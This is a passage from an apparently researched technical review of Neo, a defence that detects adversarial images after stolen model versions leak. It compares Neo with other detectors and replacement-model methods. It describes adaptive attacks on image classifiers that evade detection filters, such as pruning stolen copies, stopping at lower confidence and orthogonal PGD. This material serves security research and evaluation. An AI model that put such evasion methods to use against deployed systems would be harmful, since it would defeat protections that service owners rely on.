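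*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found the opposite for feature squeezing, a method that simplifies an input and checks whether the prediction changes. Stronger attacks got past the detector with little visible distortion on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Feature squeezing detects predictions that are easily disturbed, but a stronger attack can make the wrong prediction more stable. Neo instead detects a gap between models, which a stronger attack tends to widen.

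That tendency must have a limit. If there were no cap on the changes, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the new version would be as sure of the label as the stolen ones. Its loss would then be low, and because Neo's score can never exceed that loss, the filter would let the picture through. Within the range that Shan and colleagues tested, though, the attacker has more to gain from fitting the stolen versions less closely, provided the attack still transfers.

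### Beyond the published curve

The published curve of detection against breaches covers only CIFAR10 and stops at seven breaches. For the other three tasks, Shan and colleagues report only detection after one breach and the NBR. An owner can use the NBR to see roughly when detection fell below 77%, but not whether it declined steadily or, for example, held above 95% for five breaches and then dropped sharply. The difference matters to an owner because a steady decline gives some warning.

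The NBR also does not measure how detection changes after the limit. If detection levelled off at 70%, the filter would still stop most attacks and might be worth keeping after a ninth or tenth breach. If detection kept falling, the owner would be running ten models on every input for very little protection.

The CIFAR10 result may be optimistic. When Ding and colleagues retested Neo on that dataset with seven stolen versions, 56% of PGD attacks fooled the eighth version and passed the filter, which puts detection at about 44% and the NBR below seven.

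## Do the filters hold against attackers who know how they work?

The attacks in the tests so far tried only to fool the classifier. An attacker who has stolen one of Neo's filters knows how the next one will work and can also try to get past it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. The strongest adaptive attacks that Neo's designers tried reduced the number of breaches the system survives by up to 1.7, from about seven. Other researchers have usually been better at breaking a detector than its own designers.

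### A record of broken detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against an attacker who had the detector's parameters, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker designed the attack to evade that detector, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger.

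Carlini and Wagner also considered an attacker who knows how the owner trained the detector but does not have it. This attacker trains a substitute on separate data and uses it to build attacks, which also worked. Neo's thief is in a similar position, with less data but better substitutes, since these are stolen versions that the owner trained. Unlike the ten detectors, Neo's filter looks for signs that an input was fitted to those particular substitutes.

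Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. One of the thirteen, the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, had caught stronger attacks more often than weaker ones, as Neo does.

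The closest precedent for Neo is the original trapdoor detector, from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), because four of Neo's five authors helped build it. The designers gave Nicholas Carlini early access to their code, and he broke the basic version in two and a half hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that the detector's AUROC fell from a claimed minimum of 0.97 to 0.02, where guessing gives 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it detected none of the adversarial examples. Carlini's first attempt had already lowered the AUROC to 0.46 using a formulation that the designers had tried without success, and he could not explain why it had failed for them.

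The designers added randomness and extra layers to the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then broke the amended version in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but with the same limit on changes to the image, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 93% of the time when the detector rejected half of all clean images. Three other detectors from leading conferences also failed completely.

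Bryniarski and colleagues think earlier tests missed these failures because an adaptive attack must both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Common methods often use too much of the permitted change on one aim and fail at the other. A detector can therefore look strong in a test only because the attack balanced the two aims poorly.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. A detector is robust at distance ε around a clean image if it accepts that image with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered copy within ε/2, without rejecting any.

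The classifier runs the detector on the image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the image's assigned label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

If an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2, the clean image is within the search's range of ε/2, so the search always finds something. Anything it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, and within that distance the detector accepts only correct labels. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

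The search would take far too long with a real neural network, so the classifier has no practical use. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If a detection result implies that a classifier far better than any known one exists, the most likely explanation is that the tests of the detector were too weak.

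Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best at the time. One detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector. Passing the check proves little. *The Odds are Odd* describes one of the two detectors that passed, and that detector was among the thirteen defences broken in 2020.

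Neo's results would fail Tramèr's check if they applied to every possible attack. Tramèr adds up a detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100% to get a robust accuracy. For Neo on CIFAR10 after one breach, the three rates are 5%, 0.2% and 8.6%, which gives 86%. If this held for every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, it would imply a classifier with 86% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, but the best one Tramèr cites reached 79%.

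But Shan and colleagues claim less: Neo's filter only has to catch the images an attacker can find with the old versions, while the theorem covers every altered image within the distance, including those no attacker knows how to find. Other images nearby may fool the new version and pass its filter, and the search in Tramèr's construction could find one of them. Neo's results therefore do not imply a robust classifier, and the theorem does not contradict them.

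The theorem suggests that many such images exist, and an attacker who stole the live version could probably find them. Neo's protection therefore depends on keeping the live version secret and lasts only until the next breach.

### Attacks that fit the stolen versions less closely

Shan and colleagues gave their adaptive attackers the knowledge described earlier, including the stolen versions and a tenth of the task data but not the live version. They tested eight kinds of attack, although they count them as seven. For attacks that build on an existing method, they used PGD.

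| Attack | Largest fall in average NBR | Lowest average NBR |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly altering the image during the search | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Using weaker attack methods | at most 1 | 6.2 |
| Stopping at a lower confidence | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Moving away from the best fit | under 1 | not given |
| Imitating the features of the target label | at most 1 | not given |
| Pruning and retraining the stolen versions | at most 1.7 | about 5.5 |
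| Training imitations of the stolen versions | 1.6 | not given |
| Replacing the hidden data in the stolen versions | 1.7 | 5.4 |

The first five attacks try to fit the stolen versions less closely, so that the filter has a smaller gap to detect. Most failed because the resulting images seldom fooled the new version. With two weaker attack methods, under 12% of the images fooled it on three of the four tasks, so those attacks would have stayed below the 20% limit even without the filter. On CIFAR10, the fourth task, 37% fooled the new version, but the filter caught nearly 70% of those, so about 11% succeeded.

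Adversarial images can transfer much less often when the attack stops at a lower confidence. An ordinary PGD attack nearly always continues until the stolen versions give the wrong label a probability of 100%. Stopping at 95% instead reduced the NBR by 0.4 on CIFAR10, 0.8 on face recognition and 0.6 on ImageNet. When attackers stopped at 90%, fewer than 20% of the images transferred on every task except CIFAR10.

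This small sacrifice also gains the attacker very little directly. At a probability of 95%, the loss on the stolen version is 0.05, so the filter's score falls by only 0.05 if the loss on the new version stays the same. After one breach, a typical PGD attack on CIFAR10 scores 1.62, and the stolen version's probability would have to fall to about 33% to bring that score below an illustrative threshold of 0.5. After seven breaches, the typical score is 0.60, and a probability of 90% would be enough.

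In the most revealing test, the attacker moved images away from the best fit by just the amount that the filter tolerates. Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could find the live filter's threshold by querying it repeatedly. Of the images that transferred, 37% evaded the filter, far more than with standard PGD. But fewer than 36% transferred, so at most about 13% of attempts (0.36 × 0.37) succeeded.

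NBR does not reflect how serious this could be. Shan and colleagues do not say how many stolen versions the attacker had in this test. If a 13% success rate were possible after one breach, an attacker would need about eight attempts for one success, compared with about 580 for ordinary PGD on CIFAR10. The NBR might not change, because 13% is below the 20% limit, but an owner with a limit of 5% would have lost all protection.

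If 37% of the transferred images still evaded the filter, an attack would reach the 20% limit with a transfer rate of 54%. That is higher than this attack achieved but well below the 86.6% of standard attacks.

### The trade-off between transfer and detection

To succeed, an image must fit the new version well enough to get the wrong label without fitting any stolen version much better. An image can do both. In the earlier example with two stolen versions, change B fitted all three versions about equally well and passed the filter.

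An attacker with one stolen version cannot tell which part of an adversarial example's fit to that version depends on features that all versions share and which part depends on the version's hidden data. Fitting the stolen version less closely weakens both parts. Shan and colleagues add that the hidden data shift the loss surface in an unpredictable direction, so an attacker who moves away from the best fit must guess among a huge number of directions. Each further breach makes the guess easier by giving the attacker another version to compare.

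Randomly altering the image during the search, for example by resizing it, avoids part of this trade-off. Researchers developed these methods to improve transfer, but the methods also reduce overfitting. They lowered Neo's NBR modestly but consistently, by 0.4 to 1.0 across all four tasks. Later methods of this kind are a more plausible threat to Neo than deliberately weak attacks, because they don't have to sacrifice transfer to evade the filter.

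### Attacks built on altered copies

The other three attacks first alter the stolen versions. An attack fitted to an altered copy may not fit the stolen original closely enough for the filter to detect it. These three attacks did more damage than the first five.

In one such attack, the attacker prunes each stolen version by setting a random share of its parameters to zero, then retrains it on the small set of task data. Neo's NBR fell to about 5.5 as the pruned share rose to 30%. With more pruning, it returned to its original level because the stolen versions had become too different from the new version for attacks to transfer.

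Attackers who trained imitations from scratch on the stolen versions' answers faced the same trade-off. At first, training improved the imitations, so attacks built on them transferred better and reduced the NBR by up to 1.6. After three rounds, the imitations became so similar to the stolen versions that the filter caught more of the attacks again. The method worked only on CIFAR10 and face recognition. For skin lesions and ImageNet, the attackers could not train a good imitation, and under 2% of their attacks transferred.

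Both attacks therefore work best at an intermediate point. Shan and colleagues could find this point by measuring success against the new version, which a real attacker cannot examine directly. An attacker who has stolen several versions could still estimate it by treating one of them as the new version.

In the last attack, the attacker tries to make a stolen version unlearn its hidden data, then trains it on hidden data they choose. If this worked perfectly, the attacker could produce versions just like the owner's without another breach. On CIFAR10, the attack reduced the NBR from 7.1 to 5.4, the lowest average in any of the adaptive tests. The NBR fell by 1.5 on face recognition and 1.3 on ImageNet. It rose by 0.8 on skin lesions because the unlearning step changed the model so much that attacks transferred poorly.

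Shan and colleagues attribute the limited effect to incomplete forgetting, so the result could change as methods for removing data from trained models improve. An attacker who had stolen all the task data would not need the forgetting step.

### How far to trust these tests

An owner who accepts the results should plan for about five breaches on CIFAR10 instead of seven. But Neo's designers chose and ran all these attacks, and the trapdoor detector shows how misleading such tests can be. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that "it is likely that more advanced adaptive attacks could be designed". Ding and colleagues also call for research on stronger attacks against their follow-up system.

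A brief search in December 2026 found no attack on Neo by researchers outside the group. This is weak evidence in Neo's favour, since there is no sign that anyone has seriously tried to break it. The trapdoor detector also had a good record until Carlini broke it in an afternoon.

The published tests cover each attack only separately, although an attacker could combine random alterations of the image with altered copies of the model. They also don't include attackers who discard unpromising images before sending them, as the "highly cautious" attackers in the follow-up study do. The low transfer rates are averages over all the images, so an attacker who sent only the most promising ones might do considerably better.

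The starting point is uncertain too, since Neo's NBR was already below seven against ordinary PGD attacks when Ding and colleagues retested it.

### Detectors tested in 2026

Three detectors published in 2026 came with adaptive tests in which the attacker has both the live model and the detector. This is a harder setting than Neo's, so a lower detection rate does not mean these detectors are worse than Neo.

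The first is the most similar to Neo, because it also compares how strongly two models support a label. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both. The detector flags an input if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. The paper tests it on CIFAR10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and STL-10 (another collection of everyday images). The bypass rate below is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepted.

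| Dataset | Attack | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | PGD | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| SVHN | PGD | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR10 | CW | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | CW | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | CW | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The two rates do not add up to 100%, probably because the bypass rate uses a separate threshold for each label, set on other clean images. Two more attacks with the same limit per pixel as PGD gave almost the same results, although the verifier had not been trained on them. The CW attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead, nearly always got past the detector on CIFAR10 and SVHN, so training against one kind of change gave little protection against another on those datasets.

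Even so, the verifier did much better than four older detection scores, such as the classifier's own confidence. Attacks aimed at those scores bypassed them 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the verifier's advantage came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, attacks bypassed it 99.8% of the time on CIFAR10. The training attacks also imitated typical patterns of activity inside the network, which the paper calls signatures. Imitating signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection worse. PGD attacks on CIFAR10 bypassed the verifier 57.2% of the time with the imitation and 51.1% without it.

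Neo's score is also a fixed formula that nobody has trained against adaptive attacks. Until the owner discovers a breach, the thief has the live version and could probably evade Neo's score about as easily as the four older scores.

The second detector is meant for an owner who replaces the protected model. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to the new network instead of training another from scratch. Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing. The adapted detector averaged 0.877 across four adaptive attacks on the same three datasets.

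The paper's main measures are an AUROC of 0.877 and an accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed score threshold of 0.5. It gives no detection or bypass rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so its results can't be compared with the others. Even with that AUROC, the detector could miss most attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, as happened with the jailbreak detectors. The attacks may also have been too weak. Their weights for fooling the classifier and evading the detector did not change between tests, whereas Carlini had to adjust that balance by hand to break the trapdoor detector.

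The third detector, from *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares a whole batch of inputs with a set of clean images and tests whether the batch's features are unusually spread out or unusually sensitive to random noise. Its threshold is set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of clean batches.

On CIFAR10, the test caught every batch of ten ordinary PGD images, but only 82% of batches when the attack was adaptive. An attacker can disguise a single image more easily than a whole group, and detection of the adaptive attack rose to 99.8% with 20 images per batch and 100% with 30 or more. Combining the two measures made a large difference, since the adaptive attack reduced detection by the spread measure alone from 100% to 19% for batches of ten.

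These batches contained only adversarial images. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the test detected only 35% of the batches, even with ordinary PGD attacks. At a service where one input in 10,000 is adversarial, only about one in 200 batches of that size would contain any adversarial images. The test is better suited to a burst of attacks soon after a theft, and even then it does not identify which images in the batch are adversarial.

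## Can better replacement models keep the filter useful for longer?

Neo's filter has to catch most attacks because most of them fool the new version of the model. If fewer attacks transferred, the filter could miss a larger share of them and still keep the attacker's end-to-end success at 20%.

| Attacks that fool the new version | Detection rate needed for the 20% limit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
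| 75% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 20% or less | No filter needed |

Cutting the transfer rate from 100% to 75% lowers the required detection rate by only seven percentage points. Ding and colleagues' replacement models cut the transfer rate by about that much after seven breaches, but they helped the filter more than the table shows, because it also caught a larger share of the attacks that still transferred.

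### Models trained to have different weaknesses

Before Neo, several groups had tried to train sets of models so that an attack on one would fail on the others. Shan and colleagues adapted two of these methods to repeated breaches by deploying one model at a time and replacing it after each theft.

The first method, from *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021), trains the models to have dissimilar gradients and smooth loss surfaces. An attacker changes an input by following the stolen model's gradient. If the next model's gradient is at right angles to that direction, a short step barely changes the next model's loss. Over a longer step, the next model's gradient may turn. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length ε that starts at right angles to it can change the loss by at most βε²/2. For a step of length 1, that limit is 0.1 if β is 0.2, but 5 if β is 10, which could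 easily change the prediction. Making the loss surface smoother lowers β, and therefore the limit.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, also found that dissimilar gradients were not enough. They trained three CIFAR10 models with a penalty on similar gradients, then attacked each model with images built on the others. The models labelled only 21% of these images correctly. Their main method adds a more direct penalty on any rise in one model's loss when a training image is changed along another model's gradient. With both penalties, the models labelled 96.2% of the attack images correctly.

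The third baseline is the trapdoor defence. The table shows the average NBR against PGD.

| Method | CIFAR10 | Skin lesions | Face recognition | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Disjoint models (Abdelnabi and Fritz) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Disjoint models with varied architectures | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Trapdoors | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Neo | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

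None of the older methods reached an NBR of 2 against CW or EAD either. Varying the architecture and the training algorithm raised the disjoint models' average NBR across all tasks and attacks only from 1.14 to 1.16.

The comparison favors Neo's models because they were tested with Neo's filter, while the TRS and disjoint models had no filter. Neo's versions have an average transfer rate of 86.6%, so their NBR would be about 0 without the filter. The disjoint models were therefore better replacements on their own, at least on the three smaller tasks. Shan and colleagues do not report testing the disjoint models with Neo's filter.

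An NBR below 1 means that TRS often failed at the first replacement. The attacker had only one stolen model at that point, so ensemble attacks cannot explain those failures. Ensemble attacks probably do explain why the disjoint models usually survived one breach but not two. Both methods compare models in pairs, so they penalise attacks that follow one model's gradient. An attacker with two models looks for a change that fools both, and that change can lie in a direction that neither pairwise penalty covered. Ensemble attacks also avoid the trapdoors, which differ between versions.

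Abdelnabi and Fritz's own results for ensemble attacks are much better. They trained four CIFAR10 models and attacked one with images built on the other three. In the two combinations they report, the attacked model labelled 96.9% and 98.4% of the images correctly. Adding models to the attack made it slightly weaker, perhaps because an attacker who must fool three very different models can use less of the permitted change to exploit anything they share.

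These results are hard to reconcile with an NBR of 1.7. Shan and colleagues used the original code, but their models reached only 86% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, versus 94% in the original study. Their training may therefore have gone less well. They also describe the method as adversarial training on attacks from the other models, which differs somewhat from the penalties in the original paper. The original ensemble test used only PGD, and other attacks did better against these models. A high-confidence version of CW, built on a single model, lowered accuracy to about 80% in sets of five or more.

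Large sets of models are also hard to train. Abdelnabi and Fritz had trouble training more than five models when they compared every pair at each step, so they sampled three at a time instead.

### Choosing the hidden data

Ding and colleagues train each version separately, as Neo does, but choose its hidden data to reduce transfer from the versions already stolen. They distinguish two measures of transfer. Directional transfer is the share of attacks built on one version that fool another. It can change when the two versions are swapped, so the order of deployment matters. Compound transfer is the share of attacks built on all the stolen versions together that fool the next one.

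The owner first trains an ordinary model on the task data and records the features it computes for each image. Images with the same label form a cluster in this feature space. The owner takes a point near the edge of a cluster and moves it further out by multiplying its features by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. There may be no image with those features if the factor is larger, and the point may overlap with the task images if it is smaller.

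The owner then generates 2,000 pictures with a GAN and alters them until their features lie close to the chosen point. This resembles an adversarial attack with no limit on the size of the change. The owner gives the altered pictures the label they want to protect and trains the new version on them together with the task data. By default, the hidden images number 20% of the protected label's training images.

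All the hidden images for a label share one feature point so that they push the decision boundary in the same direction. Images from several points could push it in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

Ding and colleagues expected points far from the earlier ones to produce the most distinctive versions. They tried three measures of distance, but none correlated meaningfully with transfer. The owner therefore has to test each candidate by attacking it. The researchers trained a pool of 50 candidates for each task. After each breach, they built PGD attacks on all the stolen versions, tried them on every remaining candidate and deployed the one that the fewest attacks fooled. This greedy method picks the best version for now, without planning for later breaches. The owner does not need to know how many breaches will occur and can add candidates at any time.

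After the first breach, the pool has many candidates with low transfer. For one CIFAR10 version, picked for its low average transfer, 25 of the other 49 candidates had directional transfer below 20%, and all 49 were below 40%. But a greedy choice is more predictable than Neo's random one. An attacker who knows the rule could train their own pool and look for the kind of version that would come next. Ding and colleagues do not report testing this attack.

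### A case with straight lines

The case for choosing hidden data carefully rests on a simplified task with two labels, plus and minus. Each input is a point in a plane. Plus points lie mainly on the right and minus points on the left, but the labels are swapped in a narrow strip within a distance δ of the vertical axis, so no straight line can separate them perfectly.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which draws its boundary halfway across the shortest gap between the two sets of training points. The training points form two discs, one far to the left and one far to the right. A single hidden point labelled plus, placed between the discs, changes the shortest gap, which moves and tilts the boundary.

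Ding and colleagues define a version's attackable region as the set of minus points that it labels plus. Directional transfer from version 1 to version 2 is the share of version 1's attackable region that is also in version 2's. It is zero if the two boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross to the right of the strip, because one version then makes mistakes only near the top of the plane and the other only near the bottom.

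The third version's attackable region must overlap with an earlier version's. In the proof, its boundary is parallel to version 1's but further to the right, so its attackable region is smaller and lies entirely inside version 1's. In the worked example, the regions for versions 1 and 2 each have an area of 61.4, and version 3's has an area of 21.5 if its boundary moves as far as the hidden data allow. Compound transfer to version 3 is therefore 21.5/122.8, or 17%.

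A longer sequence has to fit more boundaries into the same space. With six versions, version 3's boundary can move only half as far, and its area grows to 38.9. This raises the upper bound on compound transfer, as the table shows.

| Versions in the sequence | Bound in the main text | Bound in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10 | | 0.40 |

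The area formula in the proof gives the right-hand column, so the main text probably leaves out a value. As the sequence grows, version 3's boundary moves closer to version 1's, and the bound approaches 0.5.

The bound assumes that attacks are spread evenly over all inputs that fool any stolen version, but an attacker can be more selective. In the sequence of six, version 5's region lies inside version 3's and has an area of 21.5. An attacker who uses only inputs that fool version 3 would succeed against version 5 about 55% of the time, compared with the bound of 32%. The proof's boundaries are also spaced according to the total number of versions, which the owner does not know in advance. The proof supports choosing hidden data deliberately, but it does not show how well the method works for neural networks.

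### Results on neural networks

Ding and colleagues built a sequence of eight versions for each of three tasks. Mean directional transfer under PGD was 19% for CIFAR10, 13% for skin lesions and 2% for face recognition. Transfer did not rise steadily along the sequence, so an attacker could not simply pick the most recent stolen version. The hidden data reduced accuracy slightly on clean CIFAR10 images (92.1% to 91.4%) and faces (98.9% to 98.6%). Accuracy on skin lesions rose from 88.7% to 90.5%, probably because the extra images helped the network generalise from a small dataset.

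Compound transfer was much higher. The table shows attack success on CIFAR10, with and without Neo's filter. The cautious attacker sends an image only if it fools every stolen version.

| Stolen versions | Without filter | With filter | Cautious attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% | 25% |
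| 6 | 71% | 25% | 27% |
| 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% | 28% |

An attack built on one version fooled another only 19% of the time on average, but an attack built on seven versions fooled the eighth 75% of the time. Low transfer between pairs therefore poorly predicts how well a replacement will resist an ensemble attack. This is also a reason to doubt methods like TRS that train on pairs.

Under Neo's 20% limit, these versions would have an NBR of 1 without the filter and about 4 with it, still below the 7.1 that Shan and colleagues reported for Neo alone. After the fourth breach, attack success stays between 20% and 28%, so an owner willing to accept a 30% limit could get through all seven.

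The main figures of 75.2% and 22.5% come from versions with hidden data for only one of the ten labels. When Ding and colleagues protected three labels, attack success on the eighth version was 85.8% without the filter and 27.0% with it. They acknowledge that a pool of candidates takes a lot of computation for large models or many protected labels, which is why they did not test ImageNet.

The choice of versions may also have made the results look slightly better. The algorithm selects each version by attacking the candidates with altered test images, and the paper does not describe a separate set of images for the final measurements. If the researchers used the same images for both, a version that happened to do well on them during selection would keep that advantage in the results. The selection also used PGD, the attack in the main results, but the method still had the lowest transfer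 of those compared when the researchers used CW or EAD, or a different network architecture.

### The retest of Neo's filter

Ding and colleagues criticise Neo because the transfer rate of attacks stays above 90% while its filter weakens. To show this, they trained model versions on CIFAR10 with randomly chosen hidden data and attacked them in the same way as their own models. These are the results for the eighth version, when the attacker had the other seven.

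| Protected labels | Hidden data | Success without filter | Success with filter | Transferred attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random, as in Neo | 99.9% | 56.1% | 44% |
| 1 | Chosen | 75.2% | 22.5% | 70% |
| 3 | Random, as in Neo | 99.4% | 49.1% | 51% |
| 3 | Chosen | 85.8% | 27.0% | 69% |

The last column follows from the two before it. With one protected label, choosing the hidden data reduced transfer by about a quarter and raised detection from 44% to 70%. The rise in detection mattered more, since on its own it would have lowered attack success to about 30%, compared with about 42% for the drop in transfer alone. Detection probably rose because versions chosen to resist attacks made with the stolen models have more distinctive loss surfaces, so an attack that does transfer fits the new version less well.

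The results for random hidden data are far worse than Neo's own. After seven breaches, the filter caught 81% of the attacks in the original study but only 44% in the retest. Both studies used CIFAR10, PGD and the ResNet-18 architecture, but they differed in several other ways:

- Neo had hidden data for all ten labels, while the retest had them for one or three. Detection was higher with three labels than with one, so covering all ten might have helped further.
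- The networks in the Neo study trained for 100 passes through the data, and those in the retest for 20.
- Shan and colleagues set the filter to a false-positive rate of 5%. Ding and colleagues do not state a rate for the retest, and a stricter one would lower detection.
- The retest counted only attacks that fooled at least one stolen version. This explains little of the gap, because attacks in the Neo study already fooled the stolen versions 97.2% of the time.

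Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and no experiment separates these causes. A faulty copy of Neo is less likely than usual, because Wenxin Ding, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao worked on both papers, and the second credits Neo's lead author, Shawn Shan, with helping to configure the experiments. The overlap also means no independent group has confirmed either result. The researchers had reason to want good figures for Neo in 2022 and to want their new method to beat it in 2024.

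An owner should therefore treat the 7.1 breaches as a result for one configuration. The comparison within the retest is more reliable than any comparison between the two papers, because the retest used the same attacks for both kinds of hidden data. The retest favours choosing the hidden data.

### Repairing the stolen model

An owner could also keep the stolen network and add a module that makes old attacks fail. Shin, Yun and Bae (2026) developed such a module in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*. They insert it after the network's first activation layer, where an attack has changed the features but has not yet affected the later layers that decide the label. They freeze the network's other parameters, except for some running statistics used to scale the features.

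The module treats the features x as a quantity that changes over time according to

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx) − εx + F(x₀).

Here x₀ is the original features, W and F contain the module's learned parameters, σ sets negative values to zero, and ε is a damping constant of 0.12. These dynamics pull the features towards a stable state. The researchers train the module on PGD attacks built on the leaked model, aiming to make that state resemble the features of a clean image. They also limit the scale of W so that the module cannot greatly amplify a small change. *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the deployed model unchanged, but adds a pre-trained transformer and adjusts only the transformer's normalisation parameters.

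After 50 passes of training, the repaired VGG-16 network labelled 90.4% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly, 84.8% under three standard attacks and 80.0% under four attacks designed to transfer. Shin and colleagues emphasise that the module needs only 5% of the training data, but with that little data, accuracy under the standard attacks was about 74% to 75% on two other architectures. Adversarial training of the whole network eventually reached 75.0% on one and 81.6% on the other. The comparison favours the module because it was trained on attacks from the leaked model, the same source used in the test, while the full networks were trained on attacks against themselves.

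Shin and colleagues tested repeated leaks. The attacker stole the network again after every three passes of training, and from the second leak onwards also got the module. After each leak, the researchers reset and retrained the module. Accuracy fell and then recovered quickly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels.

Shin and colleagues also let the attacker keep up to 30 leaked models. A module trained on attacks against the average of the leaked models' parameters lost accuracy sharply after 10 to 12 leaks, while one trained on attacks that averaged the models' gradients stayed stable through all 30. They contrast this with the 8 to 10 leaks they attribute to Neo, but the two numbers measure different things, because Neo's NBR depends on the success of targeted attacks and the module's test measures how many attacked images the network still labels correctly.

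The small amount of data needed could also help an attacker. The thief in the Neo tests has about 10% of the task data, twice what Shin and colleagues use for a quick repair. Since the rest of the network stays almost the same, the thief could train many modules on the stolen copy and build attacks that fool all of them. The attackers in the Magika study defeated several defences in a similar way. The tests with 30 stored models do not cover this kind of attack, because the attackers in them used only modules they had stolen.

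## What do the filters cost in delay, computing and upkeep?

Neo's filter computes the loss of every stolen model on every input, so each breach adds another network to run. After seven breaches, an ImageNet picture takes about 100 milliseconds to process instead of 13, and the service needs about eight times as much computing. The owner also has to keep the stolen models on the server, train replacements and decide what to do with flagged inputs.

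### One pass for every stolen version

A service runs each input through one network before any breach and through i + 1 networks after i breaches. All versions have the same architecture, so each run takes about the same time, and the total computing time per input grows linearly with the number of breaches.

Shan and colleagues report delays on an NVIDIA Titan RTX, a graphics card from 2018. One pass took 5 ms for CIFAR10 and 13 ms for ImageNet. After seven breaches, the totals were 35 ms and 91 ms, seven times the time for one pass. But running the seven stolen versions and the live one requires eight passes, which should take 40 ms and 104 ms. The paper does not explain the difference.

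The table uses the full count and assumes that the passes run one after another. The last column is for a service that needs ten processors before any breach.

| Breaches | Passes per input | CIFAR10 delay | ImageNet delay | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 ms | 13 ms | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 ms | 26 ms | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 ms | 52 ms | 40 |
| 7 | 8 | 40 ms | 104 ms | 80 |

Someone who uploads a single picture would hardly notice a 104 ms delay. But video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms for each frame, which is enough for only two ImageNet passes, so the filter would fall behind after the second breach. The smaller CIFAR10 network could keep up through five breaches.

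### What parallel hardware can and cannot save

The owner can shorten the delay by running the versions at the same time on separate processors, as Shan and colleagues suggest. The old versions do not have to wait for the live version's label, because each can compute its probabilities for all labels and the filter can look up the right one afterwards. With eight processors, the delay for a CIFAR10 picture could in principle return to 5 ms.

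A picture takes the same amount of computing whether it occupies one processor for 40 ms or eight processors for 5 ms. Ten processors can handle 2,000 pictures a second before any breach and 250 after seven, however the owner divides the work. After seven breaches, the service needs 80 processors to keep up with the original traffic.

Running networks at once may not cut the delay to that of a single pass either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a system that looks for false statements in the output of language models, using two networks that can run at once. On two A100 data-centre cards in one machine, running them together took 33% longer than the slower network should have taken alone. The cards did not share any work, so the extra delay probably arose in the rest of the machine. Eight cards in one machine might interfere with each other more.

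None of this matters much for a small service. A clinic that checks 200 images a day would need about 21 seconds of processor time daily after seven breaches, even at the ImageNet speed.

### Skipping the old versions

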